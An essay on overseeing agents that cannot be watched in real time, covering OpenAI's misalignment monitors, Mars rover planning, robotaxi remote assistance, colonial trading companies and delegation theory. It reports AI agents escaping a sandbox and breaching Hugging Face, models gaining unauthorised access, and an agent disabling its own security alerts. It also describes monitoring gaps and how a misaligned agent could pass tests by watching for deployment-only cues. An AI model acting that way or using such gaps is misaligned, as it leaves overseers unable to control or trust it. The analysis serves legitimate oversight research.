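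OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published on 29 October, describes a larger system with four automated layers and a human response. The first layer uses activation probes, small classifiers that look for worrying patterns in the model's internal activity. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, OpenAI accepts false alarms from the probes to catch as much as possible, and also sends a random 5% of the activity they don't flag to the next layer. There, a model reviews the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. If this reviewer flags something, an investigating agent reads the rest of the history, reconstructs what happened and can run code to examine the evidence. In sensitive work, as Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026) explains, a further layer compares the trace with network logs before deciding whether to alert a person.

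OpenAI's most advanced training runs and its internal Codex traffic skip the probes and go straight to the reviewer, which checks them at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises earlier work to make room for more. A single turn can contain many actions. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes. An agent that acts every ten seconds would take 180 actions in that time.

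The published results are good, but few. OpenAI replayed the recorded attack on Hugging Face with its new monitors running. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before the point when the agents had breached Hugging Face. This is weak evidence, because OpenAI expanded the monitoring after that incident, and Diario TI notes that nobody has published an independent check. A real case in September is more convincing. A model in training used a configuration error to reach the internet, the monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person started reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the run was still going. In the Medicare case, OpenAI had taken up to 54 days to write up what its agent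 had done.

Software agents can be watched more closely than people only where monitors are switched on. The Hugging Face attack in July began in internal security evaluations that OpenAI's misalignment monitors did not cover. Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026) describes further gaps. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and the AI safety group Redwood Research tested an earlier version of the monitoring system in July and August. They found that about 10% of the Codex traffic it was meant to cover may have gone unreviewed between May and July, and that there were ways to delay or disable the monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed most of these faults. Outside its most advanced training runs, alerts reach people only during working hours, and OpenAI has turned off alerts for internal Codex traffic.

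Anthropic, by the same account, reviews transcripts of its internal use after the fact. For some of this traffic it reads only a random 0.2%, and its own incidents in security evaluations, in which its models gained access to real systems without permission, fell into that part. A short calculation shows how little such a sample catches. If a fault occurs $k$ times and the overseer samples each occurrence independently with probability $s$, the chance of sampling at least one is

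$$1 - (1 - s)^k$$

If reviewers randomly sample 5% of an agent's actions, they have a better than even chance of catching a fault at least once after it has occurred 14 times. If they sample 0.2%, that takes about 350 occurrences. Sampling can therefore reveal a common fault, but it is nearly useless for catching a rare and serious one.

An agent may also interfere with the monitoring pipeline, even without meaning to. OpenAI describes an agent whose user had told it not to send Slack messages. The agent took this to include security notifications and disabled them. An employee could misread an instruction in the same way, but few employees can switch off the equipment that monitors them. The overseer has to keep the monitor and its alarms where the agent can't change them.

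Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, welcomed OpenAI's decision to withdraw its long-running model for further testing, but argued that a developer who keeps patching the latest problem is "sitting on a time bomb". His warning is worth taking seriously partly because a developer can patch only the failures it notices. Known incidents may then become rarer even if the agents are no safer, because the remaining failures are ones the monitors miss. Audits of ordinary traffic and deliberate attacks on the monitors can help estimate how many failures go unnoticed, and OpenAI lists both among its methods. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* also describes using monitoring alongside sandboxes, alignment work and safeguards that block actions outright.

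## The view that the agent should keep control and the overseer should advise and check

Blocking an action or pausing an agent works only if the command arrives in time. Engineers who operate rovers on Mars can't count on that, and neither can companies that run driverless taxis, since a car may have to brake before a distant person has seen what is in front of it. So both let the machine make the immediate decisions, while people approve its plans beforehand, answer its requests for advice, and study the record afterwards.

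Wang (2025), in *Space AI*, argues that long delays, uncertain surroundings and urgent decisions make both purely manual control and rigid programs inadequate for many future space missions. Engineers who leave the agent in control accept the pessimists' point that people can't approve every action, so they build machines that don't need such approval. These machines have to stay safe without help and recognise when they need it. There is better evidence that machines can do the first than the second.

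### Planning a drive on Mars

Anthropic's *The first AI-planned drive on another planet* gives the distance to Mars as 362 million kilometres, which a signal takes about 20 minutes to travel. On one recent drive, NASA's Perseverance rover covered 246 metres in two and a half hours. If it sent home a picture of a hazard and kept going at that average speed, it would travel about 65 metres before an order to stop could arrive.

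Its operators at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) therefore work in a cycle. They study images from orbit and from the rover's cameras, and mark out a route as a string of waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart. The rover starts a new set of instructions at each waypoint. The team simulates the commands to predict the rover's position along the route and any hazards it may meet. The Deep Space Network, NASA's system of large antennas, then transmits the plan. The rover drives the route alone, and its AutoNav system steers around obstacles between waypoints. When the pictures and measurements come back, the team sees where the rover ended up and starts the next plan from there.

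People can see from orbital images that a valley ends in soft sand, but during a drive their knowledge of the rover's position is out of date. AutoNav has current pictures of the rocks ahead, but only from the rover's viewpoint, and it can't plan very far ahead. The arrangement also works because a rover can usually stop and wait, which gives the overseer days instead of minutes to correct a mistake. Waiting doesn't help if the mistake leaves the rover stuck. In 2009 an earlier rover, Spirit, drove into a sand trap on a route that people had planned, and it never got out.

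### Two drives planned by an AI

In December 2025, JPL gave the first step of the cycle to Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Engineers supplied it with data and experience from years of rover driving. Claude analysed orbital images and slope data, identified features such as boulder fields and sand ripples, and built a path from ten-metre segments. It then revised its waypoints and wrote the commands in the rover's programming language.

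Before sending the commands, the engineers ran them through a virtual replica of the rover and checked over 500,000 telemetry variables, the measurements a spacecraft sends back about its condition. According to NASA JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), Perseverance drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December.

People made only minor changes to the plans. Where the route ran through a narrow corridor between sand ripples, the rover drivers split it into shorter segments, because they had pictures taken from the ground that showed the ripples more clearly than Claude's images did. JPL has said that the AI used the same imagery as human planners, but that seems to leave out these pictures. The correction suggests that a reviewer is most useful with information the planner lacked, since someone checking the route against Claude's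 own images might well have approved it unchanged.

The trial shows that an AI can draft a route that experts will accept with small corrections, but not that it can run a rover unsupervised, because Claude worked on Earth and people reviewed its plans before the rover moved. Two successes are also weak evidence against rare failures. If a planner stranded the rover once in every 20 drives, two drives in a row would still go well about 90% of the time. Neither JPL nor Anthropic reports a comparison with a human plan for the same ground, and both have an interest in the trial looking good. The engineers estimate that the method will halve route-planning time. If people start to review the plans less carefully because so few need changing, some of the time saved will be time once spent checking.

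### Crews under delay and a craft that sent four tones

NASA has also tested how delay affects people at both ends of a link. Frank (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, describes exercises in a mock spacecraft in which crews and ground controllers worked through routine tasks, equipment failures and medical emergencies. The delays were 1.2 to 5 seconds for a mission near the Moon, 50 seconds for an asteroid and 300 seconds for Mars. Each combination of scenario and delay had one version in which the teams worked much as they do for the International Space Station today, and another in which they had AI tools for planning and diagnosing faults, better displays and new rules for communicating.

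Workload generally rose with delay for both crews and controllers. The second version lowered workload and made coordination easier. NASA tested the tools, displays and rules together, so it is unclear which of them helped. The longest delay tested was five minutes, compared with the 20 minutes that Perseverance's operators faced.

A later trial on the space station moved more of the work on board. Over seven months, astronauts used software to manage a water analyser and a set of laptops 22 times, taking over planning and fault-finding that ground teams normally do. Crew and software together managed the analyser's activity correctly 88% of the time. That rate is encouraging for routine work but far too low for equipment that keeps a crew alive. Because the trial kept people next to the machine, it is better evidence about moving the overseer closer than about leaving an agent alone.

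NASA used Deep Space 1, an experimental craft launched in 1998, to test a way of reducing how much data ground staff had to read. Controllers normally collect a craft's telemetry with large antennas and study it for signs of trouble. In the beacon experiment, software on board assessed the craft's condition and transmitted one of four tones. The first meant that all was well, the second that something interesting but not urgent had happened, the third that the craft needed contact within a certain time, and the fourth that there was an emergency. A modest antenna could detect the tone because there was no data to decode, and staff could book a large antenna only when the tone showed that they needed one. The craft would then send a prepared summary of what had happened.

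Four tones carry just two bits of information, but that is enough for a busy overseer's first decision, whether to look at all. The tone is only as reliable as the software that picks it. If the software failed to recognise a fault, it would keep sending the reassuring tone. Silence at a scheduled time is harder to misread, because the overseer knows to investigate even if the software has stopped working.

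### How remote assistance works

Robotaxi companies use a similar division of labour over a much faster link. In remote assistance, the car keeps control and requests advice from a distant person when its software is uncertain. In remote driving, the distant person steers and brakes, so every lag or dropout directly affects the car's movement. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, sets out this distinction in *Advice, not control* (2026) and says it doesn't use remote drivers.

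More detail came out after Edward Markey, a US senator, wrote to seven companies in February 2026. His office published their replies in one file, which opens with *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), from the self-driving truck company Aurora, and includes a letter from Waymo. A Waymo car sends a request when it meets an ambiguous situation, which it may be able to handle alone. The system passes the request to an available assistant with the right certification. Some requests are as simple as checking whether a car is clean, while others call for a path around an obstacle. The answer arrives within seconds on average, and the assistant then waits for a request from any other car.

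While a request for advice is pending, the onboard system still controls whether the car drives or waits, and it usually resolves the question before the answer arrives. When advice comes, the system checks it against the current surroundings and can reject or delay it. Waymo's letter cites a video in which an assistant suggested a route, but a cyclist was about to cross it, so the car waited until the way was clear.

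If the connection fails, the car is supposed to find a safe place and pull over. Aurora's trucks do the same if, for any reason, an assistant doesn't respond, and Motional, another robotaxi company, can send staff to a car that nobody can help remotely. Tesla lets its staff drive a car remotely as a last resort, at up to 10 miles an hour. Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road at 2 miles an hour, but said in February that it had never used it outside training.

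Stopping is a good fallback when one car has a problem on an otherwise normal street, but it works less well when many cars stop at once. *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026) reports that during a major power failure in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars froze and blocked traffic because the traffic lights were out. A power cut could also make many cars request help at the same time, while the company has only enough assistants for an ordinary evening.

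### What the companies disclosed

Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of about 3,000 cars. Roughly half worked in Arizona and Michigan and the rest in the Philippines. The table gives the one-way delays reported in *Remote Back Seat Operators* by Senator Edward J. Markey's office, which collected them from the companies' letters and follow-up correspondence.

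| Company | Typical one-way delay (milliseconds) | Worst case (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 | 500 |
| Waymo, US centres | 150 | not given |
| Waymo, Philippines | 250 | not given |
| Nuro | 200 | not given |
| Motional | 300 to the assistant, 80 back | not given |
| Zoox | not given | 333 |
| Aurora and Tesla | not given | not given |

Markey objects that each company has in effect chosen its own limit on delay, and that Waymo adds needless risk by placing assistants abroad. In his report, he cites research in which a 300-millisecond delay could make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that nobody has established how much delay would be dangerous for remote assistance. Waymo replies that delay depends more on network routes than on distance. Its two American sites are over 1,000 miles apart and have the same delay. Since an assistant takes seconds to read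 and answer a request, the extra tenth of a second each way from the Philippines probably makes little difference.

Senator Markey has a better case on how often the vehicles receive help, which all seven companies refused to disclose publicly. Waymo called the figure a trade secret and argued that the raw number of requests isn't material to the system's performance, because the car resolves most of them itself. It added that requests per mile had fallen. This response addresses only part of what Markey asked, because he also wanted to know how often human input changed a vehicle's driving plan.

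The staffing figure doesn't show how often remote staff respond. Seventy people on duty around the clock provide about 42 million seconds of attention a week. If each answer took ten seconds, they could in principle respond about once for every mile of the four million that Waymo's cars drive in a week. The real rate is surely much lower, but outsiders can't tell whether it is lower by a factor of ten or a thousand. Motional reported more specifically that unusual stationary obstacles had fallen from about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 to about 6%. That share could have fallen that far even if the total number of interactions rose.

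No federal standard covers remote assistance, but the industry has a voluntary best-practice document from 2023. In 2025, Waymo had the certification company TÜV SÜD audit its assistance programme against that document. The auditors visited a site, examined training and daily operations, and confirmed that Waymo followed it. According to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*, Markey has asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, to investigate the companies' practices, and is drafting legislation.

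### Wrong advice in Austin

The companies all assured Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. In his report, Markey doubts this because of an incident in Austin, Texas, on the morning of 12 January 2026, which the federal National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is investigating. A school bus had stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its stop arms extended. Texas law requires approaching drivers to stop and remain stopped.

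According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for an oncoming school bus. It sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An assistant in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and there were no crashes. The report is preliminary, and the NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause.

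The car followed this approach until the reply arrived. It stopped, detected its own uncertainty and requested help. Waiting for the bus to leave would have been legal. In his report, Markey asks whether the assistant lacked an American driving licence or received an outdated picture. But the licence problem he identifies at Waymo concerns its staff in the Philippines, and this assistant was in Michigan. A normal delay of 150 milliseconds is also an unlikely explanation, because the bus was standing still with its signals on. Frozen or unclear video could explain the mistake, as could simple inattention.

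The car's power to reject advice is most useful when it can check the advice itself. If an assistant suggests a path with a cyclist in it, the car's sensors can detect the cyclist. But a car asks whether a bus has its signals on because its own answer isn't reliable enough, so it has little basis for overruling the reply. A more cautious design could keep the car waiting after a "Yes" from one assistant but require a second assistant to agree with a "No" before the car moved, since waiting another minute does little harm.

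### When the car sends no request

Advice can't help if the car never requests it. Waymo cars had already been passing stopped school buses in the autumn of 2025 because of a software fault, which the company described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). A software release dated 20 August had changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour. While a car waited for a school bus, the software could wrongly determine that the car was in the bus's way and then drive it on to clear the road. The report doesn't mention remote assistance. The software had reached a definite conclusion, so presumably there was no uncertainty to trigger a request.

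An invented example shows how the two kinds of mistake add up. Suppose a car meets 1,000 awkward situations and would misjudge 50 of them on its own. It asks for help in 240, including 40 it would have misjudged and 200 it would have handled correctly. The car always follows the assistants' answers, and 1 in 20 of those is wrong. The assistants fail to prevent 2 of the 40 mistakes and cause 10 new ones among the 200. The car also misjudges 10 situations without asking, which makes 22 mistakes in all. That is less than half of 50, but even perfect assistants could only reduce the total to 10, because the car never asks them about those 10 situations.

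Waymo could make its cars ask for help more readily, but many of the extra requests would concern situations the cars would have handled correctly. The example also shows why the figure that the companies withhold would be hard to interpret by itself. A car may rarely ask for help because it drives well, or because it often fails to detect its own mistakes. To tell which, an overseer needs another way to find and count the mistakes the car made without asking.

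In the school-bus cases, much of this information came from outside the cars. The buses in Austin carried cameras that film passing vehicles, and the school district reported the violations. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* shows that the regulator opened its investigation in October 2025 because of a media report about a bus in Atlanta. Waymo's own monitoring also identified an incident on 22 September that turned out to be the first known case of the fault. Its engineers worked out the cause in October. The repair took eight weeks, during which police issued at least ten citations, but by 17 November one software update had reached all 3,067 affected vehicles.

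Whether the repair was good enough is still in dispute. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reports that Waymo cars had received at least two dozen school-bus violations in Austin by late January 2026, including at least four after the update. Waymo responded that its cars safely handle thousands of school-bus encounters a week and do better than human drivers, who had committed over 10,000 such violations a year in Austin. Human drivers also cover far more miles there, so the totals don't show which is safer. Waymo's broader record is stronger. By the company's own figures, its cars had 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers over 127 million miles in the same areas.

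On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the repair had been adequate, covering 2,895 vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the update was complete. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). The lack of citations is a good sign, but schools were closed for part of that time, and a violation leads to a citation only if somebody catches it. The inquiry also has to determine which of the later incidents came from an assistant's bad advice and which from faulty software. The two look the same on a stop-arm camera, but bad advice calls for better assistants or a second opinion, while faulty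 software calls for a change to the car.

If an overseer can't rely on a car to recognise a certain kind of situation, they can keep the car away from it. Austin's school district asked Waymo to suspend service while school buses were running, and the company refused. But after Waymo's cars repeatedly entered active construction zones, California's regulator barred them from the state's freeways in November 2026. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo then stopped using freeways throughout the United States while it worked on a remedy.

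## The view that agents beyond watching must be chosen and bound in advance

An overseer who keeps a car off the freeway makes that decision before the car sets out. Some overseers have had to make most of their decisions in advance. In the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, the directors of English trading companies worked in London while their delegates traded in Canada, West Africa and India. After sending a letter to India by sailing ship, the directors could wait two years for a reply.

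Slow supervision can't stop a delegate from doing wrong, so whatever restrains him must already be in place when he acts. A trader offered a bribe, for example, may refuse it because he is honest or because he would lose a good salary. On this view, an overseer who can't watch should put the effort into choosing the delegate, instructing him, arranging his rewards and giving him a sense of shared purpose. These measures work without delay and don't require the overseer to stay alert for years, which the pessimists doubt that people can do.

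### What the Hudson's Bay Company did

In *Agency Problems in Early Chartered Companies*, Carlos and Nicholas (1990) argue that the directors of the Hudson's Bay Company understood the difficulty of controlling distant managers and reduced it through employment contracts, control systems and a social structure that suited the company's aims. The company was founded in 1670 to buy furs in what is now northern Canada. Historians had argued that slow communication left the chartered companies, which traded overseas under royal charters, unable to control their managers.

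Hill's working paper *The Agency Problem of Empire* describes the fraud that company directors had most reason to fear. A trader could use the company's knives and beads to buy the best pelts, keep them for himself, and replace them with poor pelts bought cheaply with his own goods, so that London still received the right number of furs.

The company's contracts raised pay over time, so a man sent home for misconduct lost his better-paid years. Stephen (2006), in *Masters and Servants*, traces staff pay up to 1782. Michael White, a labourer who went out in 1736, signed for £4 in each of his first two years, £6 in each of the next two and £10 in the fifth. If the company had sent him home after two years, he would have earned £8 and lost the other £22. Men who stayed beyond a first contract could usually expect to reach £14 or £16 a year, with board and lodging. Stephen agrees that rising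 pay encouraged good behaviour, but adds that new men also became more useful with experience, and that some were boys who would not have expected a full wage at first.

The company also held back bonuses until the end of a contract. Anthony Henday, a labourer and net maker, signed in 1757 for five years at £20, with another £20 at the end "if he Behaves to the Company's satisfaction". Managers could earn much more. In 1692 the directors paid George Geyer, who ran the post at Port Nelson, £100 on top of his salary for agreeing to stay another year during a war with France. That was twice the £50 annual salary that the notes to *Agency Problems in Early Chartered Companies* give for the man in charge of a neighbouring post.

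The control systems were a late form of supervision. According to Hill, the company kept rigorous accounts and inspected all cargo entering and leaving the Bay. At times it banned private trade, but it struggled to enforce the ban. It sometimes required staff to post bonds, which they would forfeit for misconduct. It also made them swear an oath, which proved largely unreliable.

The company ran each post like a large household, with the manager as its head, and came to recruit mostly from the Orkney islands, off the north of Scotland. Shared origins probably helped men live together through long winters. But the company chose Orkney partly because, during the wars with France, the navy was forcing men in London into service and the northern route was safer for ships. Stephen finds that the company developed its staffing practices piecemeal, through experiments and expedients. Its men accepted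 the language of loyalty and deference, but also used it to bargain for better terms.

Carlos and Nicholas (1993), in *Managing the Manager*, tried to measure the result by fitting a model of the company's problem with its managers to the company's records and running simulations. They found that dishonest management was a real danger but that the company "had control of its managers". This is useful evidence against the claim that delay makes control impossible, but it is indirect, because a trader who successfully swapped his furs would have left little trace in the records.

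The company had some luck too. Stephen notes that Hudson Bay offered fewer chances of private wealth than Africa or India, and that the company employed no more than 100 men there until the 1730s. With so few men there, directors in London could know many of their managers by reputation.

### Short careers in Africa, private fortunes in India

The Royal African Company, chartered in 1672, used many of the same methods with less success. It mainly traded enslaved Africans, so "control" here means only that staff served the company's interests, however cruel. Hill reports that the company paid its staff well, searched ships for illicit cargo with the Royal Navy's help, and relied heavily on bonds of up to ten times a man's annual salary. The man seldom put up the money himself; other people, usually not his relatives, promised publicly to pay if he misbehaved.

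What it lacked was long careers. Staff signed for two or three years, disease killed many of them, and almost nobody renewed. A formula that Hill devised for governors helps explain why this mattered so much. Let $B$ be the yearly amount by which a delegate's pay exceeds what he could earn elsewhere, $n$ the number of years he can expect to serve, and $x$ the number of years before a dismissal takes effect. Ignoring interest, being dismissed costs him

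$$F = B(n - x)$$

Suppose the premium is £50 a year and it takes a year for news to reach London and a dismissal to come back. A man who expects to serve ten years would lose £450 by being dismissed, but one who expects to serve three would lose only £100. To deter the second man equally, the company would have to pay him a premium of £225 a year. An efficiency wage, the economists' term for pay set above the going rate to make dismissal hurt, therefore works badly on people who don't expect to stay long. A dismissed man would forfeit the same bond however short his career, which may be why the company relied on bonds so heavily.

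High turnover also kept a common culture from forming. Stephen reports that by 1692 perhaps only a quarter of the staff at the company's African headquarters were British subjects, because its officers filled vacancies with whoever they could find on the coast. Poor control was only one of the company's troubles. It also lost its monopoly in 1698, and by the 1720s it had largely stopped trading.

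The East India Company let its staff trade on their own account, which the Hudson's Bay Company tried to forbid. Staff traded for themselves and for the company at the same time, using company resources for both. Hejeebu (2005), in *Contract Enforcement in the English East India Company*, argues that this private trade, together with the threat of dismissal, made the contracts work, and that salaries and bonds served little purpose.

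Letting traders use company resources for private business helped control them, because a trader who lost his job would also lose the resources his own business depended on. In Hill's formula, the profits of private trade formed part of $B$, and they could be far larger than any salary the directors would have agreed to pay. The arrangement gave the trader a strong reason to stay in the company's service, but much less reason to put the company's trade before his own, except where neglect would get him dismissed.

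It could also go wrong when private business failed, because a man close to ruin has little to lose by dismissal. Stephen describes how, after the 1750s, unsuccessful men in India cheated the company to hide their private debts, and turned to smuggling or even piracy.

### Governors and the people they governed

Britain's Colonial Office, the department that ran most of the empire outside India, had a harder task than any fur company because a governor's work had no single product to count and the office relied on his own reports for much of its information. In 1878 Sir Bartle Frere, governor of the Cape in southern Africa, and his colleague Theophilus Shepstone falsified reports to make the neighbouring Zulu kingdom look like a threat. The war that followed killed thousands of Zulus and cost the British government £4.9 million. The government later recalled both men. Hill suggests that Frere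 may have hoped for a reward, since the empire had often promoted officials whose disobedience succeeded. Judging delegates only by results can encourage them to take such risks.

Bonds would have ruled out many candidates, because they were often younger sons with little money. Hill therefore asks whether the Colonial Office used high salaries as an efficiency wage. If so, pay should have fallen when the telegraph reached a colony, because faster recall makes $x$ smaller and the same deterrent cheaper. Using 2,581 salary records from the 1860s to 1910, Hill estimates that the telegraph lowered pay by £34 a year, with a 95% interval from a cut of £93 to a rise of £25. Average salaries ranged from about £1,900 in the Caribbean to £6,000 in Asia, so any change was small. Governors in colonies with deadlier diseases also earned less, although their shorter expected careers should have required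 a larger premium.

These results count against the idea that London adjusted pay to deter misconduct. They don't show that governors were indifferent to losing their salaries, and official pay scales can stay the same for decades out of habit.

Hill concludes that London relied mainly on giving local settlers a stake in good government and some power over the governor. From 1848, when Nova Scotia gained control of its domestic affairs, London extended such powers to colonies with large settler populations. Elected assemblies could demand information from the governor and sometimes influence the choice of governor. Shops similarly get customers to monitor cashiers by promising a free purchase to anyone who doesn't get a receipt.

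The evidence for this is mostly the timing, and Hill acknowledges that London also had rebellions to worry about. Local monitors also had interests of their own. Governors came to favour cheap loans for their colonies at the British taxpayer's expense. Indigenous people had little or no say. Frere's war fits the theory poorly, because the Cape had gained control of its domestic affairs in 1872, and Hill thinks pressure from colonists who wanted cheap land may have helped cause the war.

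All these organisations faced delay, so delay alone doesn't explain why some succeeded and others failed. The Hudson's Bay Company had one main product, ships it could search, and delegates who expected to stay for years. Its advance measures worked because misconduct had a fair chance of coming to light eventually, and would still harm the delegate when it did. In West Africa, most delegates would be dead or gone by the time their misconduct came to light. Frere's came to light only after the war.

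### Deciding what to hand over

AI agents have no careers to protect, so the modern version of this view relies more on selecting agents and limiting their tasks. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) examines how closely an agent's aims must match its overseer's before delegation makes sense. It considers how accurate the agent's beliefs are, how well its values match the overseer's, and which options and problems it has access to (its reach).

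They begin with an overseer who would let the agent decide anything. For every set of possible acts $A$, and every act $a$ in that set, she must expect the agent's choice to be at least as good for her as $a$:

$$E[u(\text{agent's choice from } A)] \geq E[u(a)]$$

Here $u$ measures how much the overseer values an outcome, and $E$ is the average she expects given her own beliefs. Herrmann and colleagues prove that this holds only if the agent shares every preference between acts that she would have once she knew its beliefs and values. If they disagreed about even one pair of acts, delegating "anything" would include delegating the choice between them, and the agent would choose the one she thought worse. The proof assumes that the available acts are varied enough to produce such a choice. Delegating everything therefore requires near-perfect alignment.

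Delegating one kind of problem requires much less. For example, a forecaster might give a 60% chance of rain only when rain is certain, and 40% only when it is certain to stay dry, while the overseer has no idea whether it will rain. Someone offers a ticket that pays £1 if it rains. At 50p, the forecaster will buy it exactly when it is going to rain. At 90p, the forecaster won't buy it even on a forecast of 60%, although the overseer would then want it, because she knows that forecast means rain is certain. But she would have refused the ticket at that price on her own, so delegating leaves her no worse off. She can safely delegate bets on rain, even though she disagrees with the forecaster's probabilities.

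An agent's reach can matter more than its accuracy or values. In another of the paper's examples, each box holds one of several equally likely payoffs, and whoever reaches a box may open it or leave it shut. The overseer and the agent have the same beliefs and values, but the agent can reach two more boxes than the overseer.

| Box | Possible payoffs | Average if opened | Who can reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
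| 1 | −6, 3, 9 | 2 | Both |
| 2 | −8, −4, 12 | 0 | Both |
| 3 | −10, 2, 3 | −1.67 | Both |
| 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.5 | Agent only |
| 5 | 5, 5, 5 | 5 | Agent only |

The overseer and the agent would both leave box 3 shut. If every box within reach is equally likely to come up, the overseer averages 0.67 per box and the agent averages 1.9. She should delegate, and would still gain if the agent kept 1 for itself each time.

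We can extend the example with an invented sixth box that only the agent can reach. The overseer loses 10 if the agent opens it, and the agent likes to open it. The average falls to −0.08, and she would do better to keep the decisions herself. If she can bar the agent from that box, the average goes back up to 1.58 and delegation makes sense again, even though the agent's values haven't changed. For an overseer who can't watch, removing one dangerous option may be much easier than correcting the agent's values.

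Average payoff is a safer guide to choosing between such arrangements than the score Herrmann and colleagues propose, which subtracts gains from losses but also counts missed winnings as losses. In one of their examples, by this score, it is worth paying an adviser $50 to decide whether to open a box. Across the 12 equally likely cases, the adviser's choices bring in a total of $275, an average of about $23. The overseer would therefore lose about $27 on average by hiring him, while leaving the box shut would cost nothing. The mistake doesn't affect their theorem.

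### Tests that an agent can't tell from the real thing

When an overseer selects agents by testing them, a badly aligned agent may behave well until it has passed. If it knows when it is being tested, the test is worthless. Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024), in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, propose erasing the agent's memory between tests, which employers can't do to people.

In their model, the overseer runs $N$ tests that look exactly like the real task, and deploys the agent only if it takes the good action every time. An aligned agent always does. A misaligned agent gains $R$ if it takes the bad action once deployed, loses 1 if it takes the good action there, and gets nothing if the overseer never deploys it. Because it can't remember earlier rounds or tell a test from the real task, it has to use the same probability $p$ of behaving well in all of them. Its expected payoff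 is

$$p^N\,[(1-p)R - p]$$

The first factor is its chance of passing every test, and the bracket is what it can expect after deployment. If it always behaves well, it passes but gets −1. If it always behaves badly, it never gets deployed. Its best compromise is

$$p = \frac{N}{N+1}\cdot\frac{R}{R+1}$$

The table uses this formula to give a misaligned agent's chance of passing every test.

| Number of tests | Chance of passing if $R = 1$ | Chance of passing if $R = 9$ |
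|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 45% |
| 3 | 5% | 31% |
| 10 | 0.04% | 13% |
| 50 | practically zero | 0.2% |

Adding tests makes the agent behave well more often in each one, but it also gives the agent more chances to misbehave. The second effect is always larger, so more tests make catching it more likely. An agent with more to gain from misbehaving is more patient, so catching it takes more tests.

Chen and colleagues call this screening. The same uncertainty also disciplines a misaligned agent that gets through, because it may still think it is in a test. If $R$ is 9, an overseer running many tests can induce such an agent to behave well almost 90% of the time by deploying any agent whose share of good actions is just under that figure. Whether 90% is good enough depends on how much harm the other 10% does. The overseer has to commit to this rule beforehand. Otherwise, she can still screen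 agents, but discipline can't make her better off than perfect screening would.

The agent may notice clues about whether it is in a test or in real use. Chen and colleagues show that screening still works with enough tests, provided that every clue the agent might see also turns up regularly in testing. A clue that occurs only in real use breaks the guarantee, since a misaligned agent could behave perfectly until it saw one. Such clues are hard to rule out. OpenAI's simulated sessions, for example, had inconsistent tool responses. The model of Chen and colleagues also ends after a single real task, whereas a distant agent may take thousands of actions with its memory intact. By then it could infer from the length of its history that it is not being tested.

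### Conditions that nobody tested

Even an honest agent may meet conditions after departure that its tests never covered. An agent that passes 300 varied tests without a failure probably fails less than 1% of the time in situations like those tests. But if 5% of the situations it later meets are unlike the tests, and it mishandles half of those, its overall failure rate would be at least 2.5%. More tests of the same kind would not reveal this.

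The objection also applies to deciding what to delegate. To compare averages in the box example, the overseer had to know which boxes the agent would meet, and an overseer far from the agent may not know this. Herrmann and colleagues suggest that she could learn by delegating repeatedly and tracking the results, but they accept that trial and error becomes less suitable as the stakes rise. She can start with tasks where mistakes do little harm and extend the agent's permissions as its record grows. That is sensible for office work, but it doesn't help with an interstellar probe, which can be launched only once.

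She can also tell the agent to stop and wait whenever conditions look unfamiliar. This depends on the agent recognising them, which Waymo's cars didn't always do with school buses. A limit that doesn't rely on the agent's judgement is more dependable, such as withholding payment credentials so that the agent can't make a payment in any situation.

The Hudson's Bay Company faced untested conditions after 1743, when it began sending men inland to compete with French traders. It had hired them to work at posts on the coast, and many wouldn't make long, dangerous journeys without extra pay. In 1776 Humphrey Marten, one of its managers, promised £2 to every man who served inland, but the directors didn't approve this until 1779. In the late 1770s they began adding a contract clause that required men to travel inland whenever ordered, for no additional wages. Stephen concludes that the company's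 slowness to encourage inland service held back the inland trade into the 1780s. A company that runs software agents can change their instructions and retest them within days, but only after it learns that conditions have changed.

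## How fast information goes out of date

An agent's report can be accurate when sent but wrong by the time the overseer reads it. Whether the overseer can still use it to correct the agent depends on how old it is and how quickly the agent's situation changes.

### Link delay and review interval

The age of information is measured from the moment the newest report describes, even if that report took months to arrive. *Age of Information* (Yates, Sun and colleagues, 2020) gives a general way to calculate the average age.

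Suppose an agent sends a report at regular intervals of $T$, and each takes a link delay $d$ to arrive. A report is already $d$ old on arrival. The age then climbs steadily until it reaches $d + T$, just before the next report arrives and brings it back down to $d$. The average is halfway between the two:

$$\text{average age} = d + \frac{T}{2}$$

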